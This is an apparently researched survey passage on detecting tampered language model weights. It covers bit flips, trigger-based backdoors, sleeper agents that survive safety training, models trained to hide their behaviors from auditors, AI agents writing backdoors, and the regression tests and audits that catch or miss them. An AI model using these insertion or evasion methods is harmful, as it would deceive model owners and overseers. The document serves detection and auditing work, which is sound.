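The number of critical bits also depends on how the owner stores the model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, flipped bits in Llama-2-7B one at a time and found at least 61 that each pushed perplexity to 1,000 or more. With that many critical bits, about 18 of Liu and Chen's trials should have failed instead of one. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wang's team used one INT8 scale for a whole weight matrix, while Liu and Chen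 used a separate one for each output of the matrix. A single scale has to fit the largest weight in the matrix, so the steps between stored values are larger and a flip changes a weight by more.

Even when none of them hits a critical weight, 15.5 million flips cause a detectable change. Liu and Chen also tested a way of storing the weights that spreads the influence of critical ones over many others. With this protection, the highest perplexity in 1,000 trials on Llama-2-7B was 6.36, and the loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the unprotected clean model. An owner who had recorded the clean value would see the increase immediately, although the model would still write normally.

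The contrast between random and chosen flips is just as large when the number of flips is equal. In Huang's experiment, one random flip lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score by about 1.6 points on average. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) reports that an earlier method, which flips one chosen bit, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score to zero on all three of the paper's benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia. In Liu and Chen's experiments, between 2 and 18 chosen flips were enough to raise the perplexity of each of eight models above 100.

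Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, compared flipping chosen bits with flipping 15 random ones. Accuracy was 5.2% for the most harmful chosen group and 57.3% for the random group. They also report that a model with seven billion weights scored 40.7% after 500 flips and 15.3% after 5,000. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 4.8% and one with 70 billion scored 58.4%. These figures suggest that larger models tolerate more damage. They are weaker evidence of how much random damage a model can take, because the paper does not make clear whether the flips in this series were random.

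All these collapses are easy to detect. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip only to cause the most damage gets a model that writes gibberish, which a short perplexity test will reveal.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

Xu's team wanted models that answer wrongly but still write readable text. They flipped 50 bits in INT8 copies of five language models and measured accuracy on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K and TriviaQA (factual questions), along with perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each cell gives the score before and after:

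| Model | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 → 5.1 | 65.7 → 7.6 | 74.8 → 12.6 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.4 → 8.1 | 72.3 → 12.3 | 66.2 → 10.8 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2 → 2.6 | 76.0 → 8.7 | 70.9 → 8.9 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.1 → 1.8 | 83.2 → 0.0 | 74.7 → 4.4 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.3 → 1.7 | 94.7 → 9.1 | 78.5 → 6.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

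When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the altered Llama-3.1-8B answered in a well-formed sentence that it was Mauna Kea in Hawaii. A reader who didn't know the answer would have no reason to suspect tampering, since unaltered models also make confident mistakes.

The team had GPT-4o rate how natural the answers sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, and told it to ignore whether they were correct. They compared their copy of Llama-3.1-8B with two others that also had 50 flipped bits. One came from a method designed to remove a model's safety refusals, and the other from a method designed to wreck the model:

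| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Naturalness on GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.7 | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Safety refusals removed | 60.1 | 61.1 | 33.1 |
| Wrong but fluent | 7.6 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Wrecked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 550,000 |

The copy that failed nearly every problem sounded slightly more natural than the one that solved 60% of them. A program that scores fluency, or a person skimming the output, would flag only the wrecked copy.

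The rise in perplexity is very large relative to the model's own clean value, although Xu and colleagues call it moderate, which it is compared with 550,000. Perplexity tripled, which means the loss rose by 1.13 per token, while Altenbernd's healthy training runs with different seeds differed by about 0.006. An owner who had recorded the original perplexity would have caught all five altered models immediately.

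Perplexity fails as a check here only when the owner has nothing to compare it with. The clean models had perplexities from 11.0 to 28.1, and an owner might mistake the altered Qwen3-8B, at 52.9, for a weaker model. Four of the five altered models would also have passed Liu and Chen's threshold of 100, although none of them solved more than about one in eight mathematics problems.

Perplexity rose much less than accuracy fell, partly because mistakes affect the two tests differently. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token of an existing text, so the preceding words are always correct. In a mathematics problem, the model continues from its own work, and an early mistake usually ruins the answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time solves about 66% of such problems, while one that does so 77% of the time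 solves about 7%.

This cannot explain TriviaQA, whose answers are often only a name. The reason there is probably that names, dates and numbers make up a small share of ordinary text, so a model can lose many of them and still predict the words in between.

Perplexity can even improve when a model gets worse. Xu's team made the copy of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 63.1% on GSM8K as a control, with 50 flips selected only to keep perplexity low. Its perplexity fell from 19.5 to 14.1, normally a sign of a better model, but it became slightly worse at mathematics. A test that raises an alarm only when perplexity rises would have passed this copy, so the owner should investigate a large unexplained change in either direction.

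### Two changed answers

Guo and colleagues aimed for a much narrower effect. They altered three models to give specific wrong answers to two questions: who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest. The altered Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo. Altering the INT8 copies took between 4 and 13 flips.

They conclude that performance on unrelated tasks stayed high, but their tables give no scores for the unaltered models. Xu's team tested the same three models in INT8 before altering them, so their clean scores are the nearest available baseline. Each cell gives Xu's clean score followed by Guo's score after the change:

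| Model | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3, 56 | 65.7, 65 | 74.8, 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2, 76 | 76.0, 81 | 70.9, 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.1, 62 | 83.2, 65 | 74.7, 52 |

The two teams clearly tested in different ways. Two of the altered models scored higher on DROP than the clean ones, and Guo's team had switched off the DeepSeek model's reasoning. The Qwen3-8B that Guo's team altered also had a WikiText perplexity of about 8, a third of what Xu's team measured for the unaltered model. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little. But TriviaQA scores are 23 to 39 points lower for all three altered models, which suggests damage to factual knowledge well beyond the two chosen questions.

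A comparison within Guo's results also supports this. One BF16 copy of Qwen3-8B had only the president changed, and another had only the mountain changed. Both scored about the same on GSM8K (84% and 83%), but on TriviaQA the president copy scored 49% and the mountain copy 62%. Unless changing the mountain improved the model's general knowledge, changing the president lowered the TriviaQA score by at least 13 points. Perhaps a model that is more likely to produce one name also produces it in answer to other questions.

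Forcing less plausible answers did more harm. Making Qwen3-8B name "Sakiko" as the president and "Mount Anon" as the mountain took 32 flips, and the model's scores fell to 52% on DROP, 60% on GSM8K and 32% on TriviaQA.

An owner who ran only DROP and GSM8K would probably have accepted the altered Qwen3-8B that named Harrison and Chimborazo. With TriviaQA, the owner would probably have noticed a problem, but because of the alteration's side effects, since the two changed answers are far too few to move a score.

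### Where perplexity and benchmarks disagree

Wang's team measured a model's perplexity and its accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU after single-bit flips. On Llama-2-7B, one of their five methods for choosing bits selected 64. Flipped one at a time, 61 of these raised perplexity from 8.43 to 1,000 or more, but only one of the 64 cut accuracy by at least half.

Guessing mostly explains the disagreement. A broken model can still guess, so the weaker a model is to begin with, the less its multiple-choice score can fall. The clean model scored 47.1%, and guessing among four options scores about 25%, so even a complete collapse removes only 47% of its accuracy. Mistral-7B scored 64.1% when clean, so falling to the level of guessing would remove 61% of its accuracy, and 62 of the 64 flips chosen by the same method cut its accuracy by at least half.

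Multiple-choice scoring can also hide that a model no longer answers. For 60 of the 64 flips on Llama-2-7B, the model's most probable token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of questions. Often it was a line break or a blank. The accuracy figures make sense only if the scoring compared only the probabilities of the four letters. The model would have scored close to zero on a test that required it to write out an answer.

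In other cases, perplexity was less revealing than accuracy. With another of the five methods, 44 of 64 flips on Mistral-7B cut accuracy by at least half, but only 37 raised perplexity to 100 or more. At least seven flips therefore cut accuracy by half or more while leaving perplexity below 100. Perplexity may still have been well above the clean value of 8.95 in those cases, so this is again more an argument against using a fixed perplexity threshold than against perplexity itself.

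A regression suite needs held-out text because it covers every kind of word and is sensitive to damage spread thinly over the whole model. It also needs tasks with definite answers, because the few words that make an answer right have little effect on an average over text. Some of those tasks should require written answers, since a model can score points on multiple choice by guessing. The suite should include both factual questions and mathematics, because Guo's altered Qwen3-8B probably lost about a third of its trivia score with no visible loss in mathematics.

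Some damage shows up more clearly in the pattern of answers than in the score. On Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of Wang's flips made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, while accuracy fell by less than a tenth. The repeated answer was usually A. An owner can check for this without running more tests, by counting how often the model gave each letter.

An alteration can also do harm while leaving both accuracy and perplexity nearly unchanged. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) altered models to stop writing much later than they should. On Llama3-8B, one flip made the answer to every test prompt run to the maximum length, and between one and four flips did the same on all ten models they tried. The change lowers the probability of the marker that ends an answer and leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens as they were. Ordinary held-out text rarely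 contains that marker, so perplexity should hardly change. The ranking of the multiple-choice options A, B, C and D also stays the same. The owner has to record how long the answers are to catch this damage.

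## Narrow changes that leave ordinary scores almost unmoved

Most of the damage in the experiments on finished weights lowered some ordinary score, so the owner could detect it by running the right test. A backdoor can leave all of these scores almost unchanged. Apart from the theorems on undetectable backdoors, the evidence for this comes mainly from comparing clean scores (results on inputs without the trigger) before and after the change.

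### Clean scores from 2017 to 2024

*BadNets* (2017) describes two image classifiers that were altered to misclassify images containing a certain mark or sticker, with little change in their accuracy on ordinary images. The first, which read handwritten digits, misread 0.50% of ordinary test images before the change and 0.48% after it. The altered version gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 99% of images with a small bright mark in one corner. Altered versions of the second, which classified traffic signs, mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs carried a certain sticker. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% before the change and between 87.1% and 90.2% afterward, depending on the sticker.

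The version triggered by a picture of a bomb had the lowest of these averages. Its accuracy over all signs fell by only 2.9 points, but its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner who checked each type of sign separately would have had good reason to investigate.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. The change had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could have found it.

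*BadEdit* (2024) compared several ways of giving language models a backdoor with a trigger. These are some of the clean scores for GPT-J:

| Copy of GPT-J | Sentiment | News topics | Conversational questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.66% | 68.90% | 55.60% |
| Altered with the 2017 technique | 49.08% | 37.59% | 37.50% |
| Altered with BadEdit | 92.55% | 68.87% | 55.50% |

Any regression test would catch the copy in the second row. The older technique did less damage with far more training data, but the resulting copy still scored only 40.2% on the conversational questions. The BadEdit copy lost at most about a tenth of a point on these three tests, and it produced the attacker's answer for nearly every triggered input on the first two.

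*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the backdoors survived the standard methods. Training against unsafe behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Those models looked safe in evaluations but kept the hidden behavior.

### Eighteen altered checkpoints

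Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed clean scores in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. They had an AI model, DeepSeek Flash, alter the weights of three small open models in 18 sessions. Each altered model was supposed to call a positive review negative when a section sign (§) stood alone at a set place in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. Half the sessions used IMDb film reviews and half used Yelp business reviews.

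The altered models obeyed the trigger 99.2% of the time on new reviews of the kind used in their session, and 97.6% of the time on the other kind. The unaltered models had called between 0.7% and 5.1% of those positive reviews negative. The team then ran a regression suite on every altered checkpoint and its original. This table gives the average changes, in percentage points except for perplexity:

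| Test | Questions | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | SmolLM3-3B | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice tasks | 6,026 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Following instructions | 541 | −0.80 | +0.03 | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| GSM8K, any answer format | 512 | −2.54 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.91 |
| GSM8K, strict answer format | 512 | −2.57 | −0.10 | −2.41 | −1.69 |
| Perplexity on WikiText | – | +0.16% | +0.70% | +0.43% | +0.43% |

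Liu and colleagues consider these shifts "within normal noise". That fairly describes the multiple-choice average, but the mathematics averages combine edits that did no measurable damage with others that did a good deal of damage.

### Which edits a paired test would have caught

For each edit, the team counted how many strict-format GSM8K answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. These counts are all that the one-sided McNemar test of Kübler and colleagues needs. The table shows the result for nine of the 18 edits. The last column gives the probability of at least that many losses if losses and gains were equally likely:

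| Edit | Answers lost | Answers gained | Change in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Yelp no. 2 | 50 | 18 | −6.25 | 0.007% |
| SmolLM3, IMDb no. 1 | 63 | 30 | −6.45 | 0.04% |
| Qwen, IMDb no. 2 | 30 | 11 | −3.71 | 0.22% |
| SmolLM3, Yelp no. 1 | 64 | 35 | −5.66 | 0.23% |
| Qwen, IMDb no. 1 | 23 | 7 | −3.12 | 0.26% |
| Qwen, Yelp no. 3 | 22 | 8 | −2.73 | 0.81% |
| SmolLM3, IMDb no. 2 | 51 | 32 | −3.71 | 2.4% |
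| Llama, Yelp no. 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.59 | 19% |
| Qwen, Yelp no. 1 | 13 | 10 | −0.59 | 34% |

At the usual 5% threshold, the test flags the first seven of the 18 edits. Chance alone would produce about one flag in 18 tests. Dividing the threshold by 18 to allow for this leaves five flagged edits. Comparing only the total scores would have flagged three.

The Qwen and SmolLM3 edits each lowered the score by 3.71 points, but the evidence against the Qwen edit is ten times as strong because it flipped only 41 answers, while the SmolLM3 edit flipped 83.

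In the three SmolLM3 cases, most of the lost answers contained the right number. Strict scoring accepts an answer only if four hash marks precede it, and the altered models often left the marks out. In one problem, the original model ended with the marks and the number 19, while the altered one wrote that the final answer was 19. Of the 63 answers that the worst of these edits lost, 52 failed only because the marks were missing. Under scoring that accepts any format, that model's result didn't change, and neither of the other two would have raised an alarm.

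Whether these are false alarms depends on what the owner is checking for. The models were about as good at arithmetic as before, so the owner could ignore the result when checking for a loss of ability, but not when checking for tampering, because the models' usual behavior had changed for no known reason. A regression suite that ignores differences in format discards this kind of evidence.

The four Qwen edits did real harm, lowering scores by 2.73 to 6.25 points in either format. The model with the worst edit, Yelp no. 2, sometimes stopped halfway through a calculation. When asked for the combined size of two teams, it answered 20, the size of one team, while the original model went on to add the other 13. Yet its average on the seven multiple-choice tasks fell by only 0.05 points, and its perplexity rose by 0.33%. An owner who ran only those tests would have accepted a model that had lost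 more than a fifth of its correct math answers.

The lack of alarms for Llama is weak reassurance, because the unaltered model hardly ever wrote the hash marks and so got only 12 of 512 answers correct under strict scoring. One edit lost 10 of those 12 and gained 7 others, and the test raised no alarm. The owner should choose a test on which the original model does reasonably well. When any answer format was accepted, the original Llama scored 42.19%, and the same edit raised its score by 2.73 points.

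That edit did, however, raise perplexity by 3.92%, the most of all 18 edits, or a rise in loss of 0.038 per token. An owner who had recorded the original perplexity on the same text would notice this. The average rise in perplexity over all 18 edits was 0.43%, or a rise in loss of 0.0043 per token. That is less than the spread of 0.006 between healthy training runs in Altenbernd's experiment, so nobody judging a run in progress could see it. An owner with a reference model probably could, because both copies predict the same text and most rounding noise averages out.

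One edit that passed every test changed 6,144 of Llama's 1.24 billion weights, or 0.0005%. The edited model followed the trigger on at least 99.8% of positive reviews of either kind. No strict-format GSM8K answer flipped, and perplexity changed by less than 0.005%. The edited model gave two more correct answers than the original on the 6,026 multiple-choice questions and one more on the 541 instruction prompts. A careful tester with a reference model would have found nothing in these scores to investigate, although a file digest would have exposed the change immediately.

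A larger mathematics test would have detected more of the others. The 18 edits flipped 7.8% of the GSM8K answers on average. At that flip rate, by the power formula, a 512-question test has about a 39% chance of detecting the average drop of 1.69 points, and the full benchmark has about a 71% chance. Adding multiple-choice questions would hardly help, because the largest fall in the seven-task average for any edit was 0.06 points. Even if only 1% of answers flipped, detecting a drop that small with 80% power would take about 170,000 questions.

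These calculations also depend on favorable conditions. The team ran both copies with the same software and settings in 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding contributed little to the flips. Legitimate fine-tuning or compression would also flip answers, and that extra noise might hide some of the seven alarms.

### Errors that cancel

The backdoors also changed how the models classified ordinary reviews, in a way that overall accuracy hides. If a test contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, then

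change in accuracy = −(Δe₁ + Δe₀)/2

where Δe₁ is the change in the error rate on positive reviews and Δe₀ the change on negative ones. An alteration that pushes the model toward "negative" raises the first and lowers the second, so the two partly cancel.

On ordinary reviews of a kind not used in the session, the altered Llama models' error rate was 0.73 percentage points higher for positive reviews and 0.55 points lower for negative ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, even though an average of 46.5 classifications flipped in each set of roughly 4,090 reviews. An owner who counted errors separately for each class would have seen two shifts, each at least six times as large as the drop in accuracy.

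The effect was much stronger on inputs that resembled the trigger. With two section signs separated by a space instead of the single one, the share of positive Yelp reviews that one altered Llama model labeled negative rose by 7.48 percentage points, but the model's overall accuracy rose by 5.35 points. The formula implies that its error rate on negative reviews fell by about 18 points.

An unexplained improvement can also be evidence of a change. One altered Qwen model classified ordinary Yelp reviews 4.67 percentage points more accurately than the original, a net gain of 191 reviews out of 4,090. The one-sided test would pass this model because it looks only for losses. A two-sided test, which also looks for gains, would flag a difference of that size no matter how many reviews had switched between right and wrong.

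In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) had AI models write edits to copies of a small Qwen model that sorts news articles by topic. The altered copies labeled every article as sports when a certain word was added. Accuracy on articles without the word changed little, from 94.79% to 94.50% in one copy, from 95.35% to 95.16% in another, and from 72.70% to 73.40% in a third, which had no training on the task.

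In the first of these copies, accuracy fell by 22 of 7,600 articles, enough to trigger an alarm if no more than about 160 articles flipped. The share of other articles wrongly labeled as sports rose from 0.70% to 0.95%, or from about 28 to 38 out of 3,990. Those ten extra errors would trigger an alarm if no more than about 30 of these articles had moved into or out of the sports category. An owner who doesn't know the attacker's target would have to run this test for every category and allow for the extra false alarms.

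### Larger models and shorter tests

Liu's models have at most three billion weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, altered models with 8, 27 and 31 billion weights that work as agents, issuing commands to a computer by themselves. Each altered model was supposed to issue a particular command when the trigger appeared. The command was harmless in the main tests. The 8-billion model issued it in at least 98.6% of triggered sessions, and none of the three issued it in any test session without the trigger.

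The team ran ordinary capability tests on the 27-billion model, Qwen3.6-27B. In one altered version the trigger was part of the user's request, and in the other it appeared later, while the agent was working:

| Test | Unaltered | Trigger in the request | Trigger during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 mathematics | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
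| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent has to complete on a computer. The original model completed 41 of 88 and each altered version completed 37, which Zeng and colleagues call "modestly lower". If real, this would be the largest effect of the narrow edits on a current model of useful size, but the benchmark has too few tasks to tell. A net loss of four tasks can't reach the 5% threshold in a paired test. Even if four tasks went from success to failure and none went the other way, chance would produce that result one time in 16. If 10% of tasks change outcome between the two models, detecting a drop of 4.5 points with 80% power takes about 300 tasks.

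The team ran each 30-problem AIME test eight times. The largest drop, 4.2 points, equals little more than one problem. These scores rule out a collapse, but they would not reveal damage as small as the 2.73-point loss in one of Liu's Qwen edits.

The team also compared the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to each next token on ordinary inputs. The KL divergence averaged 0.0021 and 0.0024 for the two versions in the table. By a standard inequality, the average total variation distance can't exceed the square root of half the average divergence, which is about 0.035 here. By Felicio's rule of thumb, the most probable token therefore changed at no more than about 3.5% of positions. Less refined versions of the edits were easier to detect. On the 8-billion-parameter model, some had average divergences of 2.8 and 6.9, over a thousand times those of the refined versions.

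Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to insert backdoors into models from 14 architecture families and reports how much the outputs of two of them changed on ordinary text. In Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion weights, changing about 0.0002% of the weights produced an average KL divergence of 0.000015, and the most probable next token stayed the same at every position tested. In the much smaller GPT-2, the divergence was 0.926, far above the paper's limit of 0.01.

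The Phi-2 figures come from eight short prompts, and Tanveer warns that they don't show identical behavior on other inputs. If the prompts contained 160 positions in total, perfect agreement would still be compatible with changes at nearly 2% of positions elsewhere. The GPT-2 result is also hard to interpret, because when he fine-tuned GPT-2 on ordinary text without a backdoor, the divergence from the original was 0.862. An owner who expected a fine-tuned model could mistake the backdoored copy for a normal one.

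Legitimate changes can also hide tampering when they improve the score the owner cares about. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) starts with a small Qwen model that solved 7.7% of the problems in MATH-500. A legitimate repair to the weights raised this to 51.5%. A second version of the repair, which changed the same weights, raised it to 50.5% and also made the model begin its output with a fixed phrase when a certain tag followed the prompt. The model produced the phrase for 94.7% of the tagged prompts in one test and for none of the 283 untagged ones.

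Either version would satisfy someone who had asked for better mathematics. The version with the hidden phrase did slightly better on GSM8K, with 905 correct answers out of 1,319 against 892 for the honest repair. Without the honest repair as a reference, the owner would have to compare the model with the original, and a one-sided test for losses in mathematics would show a very large gain.

Mendoza-Smith required in advance that the data rule out a loss of more than five points in instruction following. The version with the hidden phrase followed 167 of 283 instructions, and the honest repair followed 171. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 4.8, so the result did not meet the requirement.

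### Changed facts and weakened skills

A change without a trigger is easier to find because the altered behavior appears whenever someone asks about the affected subject. Whether a regression suite catches it depends mostly on which subjects its questions cover.

ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, so its scores could not have shown how the model answered questions about the moon landing. Huynh and Hardouin nevertheless conclude from their ToxiGen result that evaluation can hardly detect a change like theirs. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the altered fact if someone had read the answer. Their company was also developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had an interest in showing that benchmarks fail.

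An automatic test needs at least five questions about a fact to raise an alarm at the 5% threshold. The probability that every answer goes from right to wrong by chance is 1 in 16 with four questions and 1 in 32 with five. To check 1,000 facts with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the owner has to divide the threshold by 1,000, which raises the requirement to 15 questions per fact, or 15,000 in all. The questions should also test each fact in different ways, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to change together.

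No test suite can cover every fact stored in a model, so an attacker who changes an obscure one has a good chance of escaping detection. Side effects may still reveal the change, as the drop in trivia scores probably would have in Guo's experiment.

Specialist skills are easier to check because an owner can list the ones that matter and test each separately. The mathematics test exposed Liu's worst Qwen edit, even though that edit did not target mathematics.

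Results become unreliable when they are split into categories with too few prompts. The instruction-following test in Liu's experiment covers 25 kinds of instruction. On average, scores for adding a postscript fell by 6.0 points and scores for writing in capitals rose by 4.0, while the overall score fell by 0.44. Some categories have only 10 to 26 prompts, so if two or three prompts change between pass and fail, the category's score for one edit can move by many points. An owner who suspects that a particular skill was altered should write more questions about it instead of relying on the few in a general benchmark.

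### Who chose the tests

In nearly all of this work, the researchers who altered the model also chose the tests. Most wanted to show that a backdoor can escape notice, and their case is more persuasive if the scores barely move. The evidence is therefore stronger when the test suite is larger. Liu's team fixed the questions and their order in advance and reported every edit, including the ones that did badly. Results from one toxicity benchmark or eight prompts support a much weaker conclusion.

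In Liu's experiment, the regression suite probably caught a larger share of edits than it would against an attacker who knew the suite. DeepSeek Flash had to pass a hidden check before it could submit an altered model, but that check used only reviews, not mathematics. An attacker who could run the owner's mathematics test would discard the seven edits that failed it and keep one of the eleven that passed.

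The hidden behaviors were simple: a wrong label, a fixed phrase or a short command. These are easy to measure, and a model may need only a small change to produce them. Nobody in these studies tried to make a model give subtly worse advice across a whole field whenever a trigger appeared. That might require changing much more of the model and affect clean scores more, but the experiments so far haven't measured this.

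### Training after the test

Owners often continue training a checkpoint after testing it, and two of the older experiments show that a backdoor can survive this further training. In *BadNets*, the researchers retrained part of their altered American traffic-sign model on ordinary Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, 2.2 points better than one derived from the unaltered original, but only 61.6% when the signs carried the trigger. The backdoors in *BadEdit* still worked on at least 85% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on a full set of clean examples.

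In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless training data can bring out a backdoor that doesn't appear without it. They used number lists that a model had written while under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, and each one answered a request from a user called Michael. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when the user was Michael. A second copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and always answered everyone else in English.

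More training on the original lists didn't have this effect. With as many training steps as the largest mixture, the model still never answered in German, and with 20 times as many of the suspicious lists it did so at most 4% of the time. Several other experiments had similar results:

| Hidden behavior | Suspicious data alone | With ordinary data added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
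| Qwen3-8B gives harmful answers under a particular instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier reads marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The team thinks the model can't learn from the suspicious data alone what the behavior depends on. Every example contains both the name Michael and a request for numbers, and the model mostly connects the behavior with the request. An ordinary conversation contains no such request, so the behavior doesn't appear. The added lists contain the request without the behavior, which leaves the name as the only possible cue. This fits the finding that the added data had to resemble the suspicious data. When the team replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

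A model trained only on the first dataset had no backdoor, so its owner would have found none even by testing with the right trigger. Clarke and colleagues conclude that developers can't always judge a batch of training data in isolation. The same may hold for a checkpoint that passes its tests and then receives further training, but the experiments don't establish this. The researchers mixed both kinds of data in a single training run, and a model that sees the suspicious data first and the ordinary data later might learn something different. They also used small models and didn't test full training from scratch or full fine-tuning of larger ones.

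Until somebody runs the experiment in sequence, it is prudent to repeat the regression tests after every round of training, even if the new data is clean. The tests would catch behavior that shows up on ordinary inputs, but they would have missed the German answers unless a test prompt came from a user called Michael.

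## Trials in which auditors search for a hidden change

An auditor can go beyond a regression suite's fixed list of questions by reading each answer and following up on anything odd. To measure how well this works, researchers use model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a hidden behavior. Only the researchers know what the behavior is, so they can count how often the auditor finds it, which they couldn't do with a checkpoint of unknown history.

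### An AI auditor that asks questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some models, for example, give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and others subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team instilled each behavior by training some models on conversations that display it and others on invented documents that describe it. It then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four models per behavior.

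The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model for a limited time and then submitted ten guesses, and the team counted a success if any of them was right. These are the success rates with some of the tools the agent could use:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Plus adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
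| Plus many replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

Auditors could find behaviors that show up in ordinary replies, such as constant flattery, through conversation alone. The three best tools used a helper model to write a wide range of inputs and ran the suspect model on all of them. Without the helper model, they did no better than conversation.

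Having the model write the user's messages was especially useful for the model that praised Anthropic's staff. That model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the praise. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely succeeded through conversation alone.

Some tools hindered the agent. Models that it had pushed toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. In other cases, the agent misread the evidence it had. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the automated summaries described this accurately, but agents reported it as flattery.

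How the team trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training.

These rates are hard to apply to a real checkpoint. All 56 models contain a hidden change, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An owner who received ten guesses about a checkpoint would also have to work out which, if any, was true.

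### Perplexity differencing

A method called perplexity differencing raised the agent's average success rate on AuditBench to 73%. It gives the auditor revealing text to read, so the auditor doesn't have to think of the right question. It works as follows:

1. Collect about 10,000 openings, each three tokens long, from ordinary web pages, computer code or other general text.
2. Have the suspect model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.
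3. Calculate the perplexity of each continuation under the suspect and under a reference model.
4. Sort the continuations by the difference and read those at the top of the list, where the reference's perplexity is high and the suspect's is low.

The tester can present an opening as plain text or as the start of the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything."

Suppose the suspect model generates a strange sentence and assigns each token a probability of 1/2, while the reference model assigns each token 1/100. The sentence's perplexity is 2 under the suspect model and 100 under the reference model, a difference of 98. For an ordinary sentence, the perplexities might be 2 and 3, a difference of 1. The strange sentence therefore ranks far above the ordinary one by this difference, even though nobody had prompted the model about its subject.

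A routine perplexity test would probably miss the same behavior because it uses text that people wrote. Perplexity differencing uses text that the suspect model generates, so anything the model has become more likely to write may appear. Ranking the continuations also avoids the dilution that averaging causes. If 20 of the 10,000 continuations resemble the strange sentence, they add only 0.2% × ln 50, or about 0.008, to the average difference in loss, but they take the first 20 places on the list.

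The method depends on leakage, where a model shows a hidden behavior outside the situation it was meant for. Fine-tuning often makes a model slightly more likely to produce the new behavior everywhere. The method's developers tested 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion weights and found leakage in the vast majority. Models with backdoors often produced the hidden behavior without the trigger. When that behavior was a fixed sentence, the sentence typically came first in the ranking and appeared many more times further down.

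A model can leak content it has not memorized. Some of the 76 models were trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior and began to misbehave more generally. Their top-ranked continuations included kinds of misbehavior absent from the training data.

The original model is the best reference, but comparison with a model from the unrelated OLMo family revealed the hidden behaviors almost as often, presumably because any model without the behavior assigns it low probability. This is a considerable advantage for an owner who has lost the trusted copy of the same model that most of the sensitive comparisons in the earlier experiments required.

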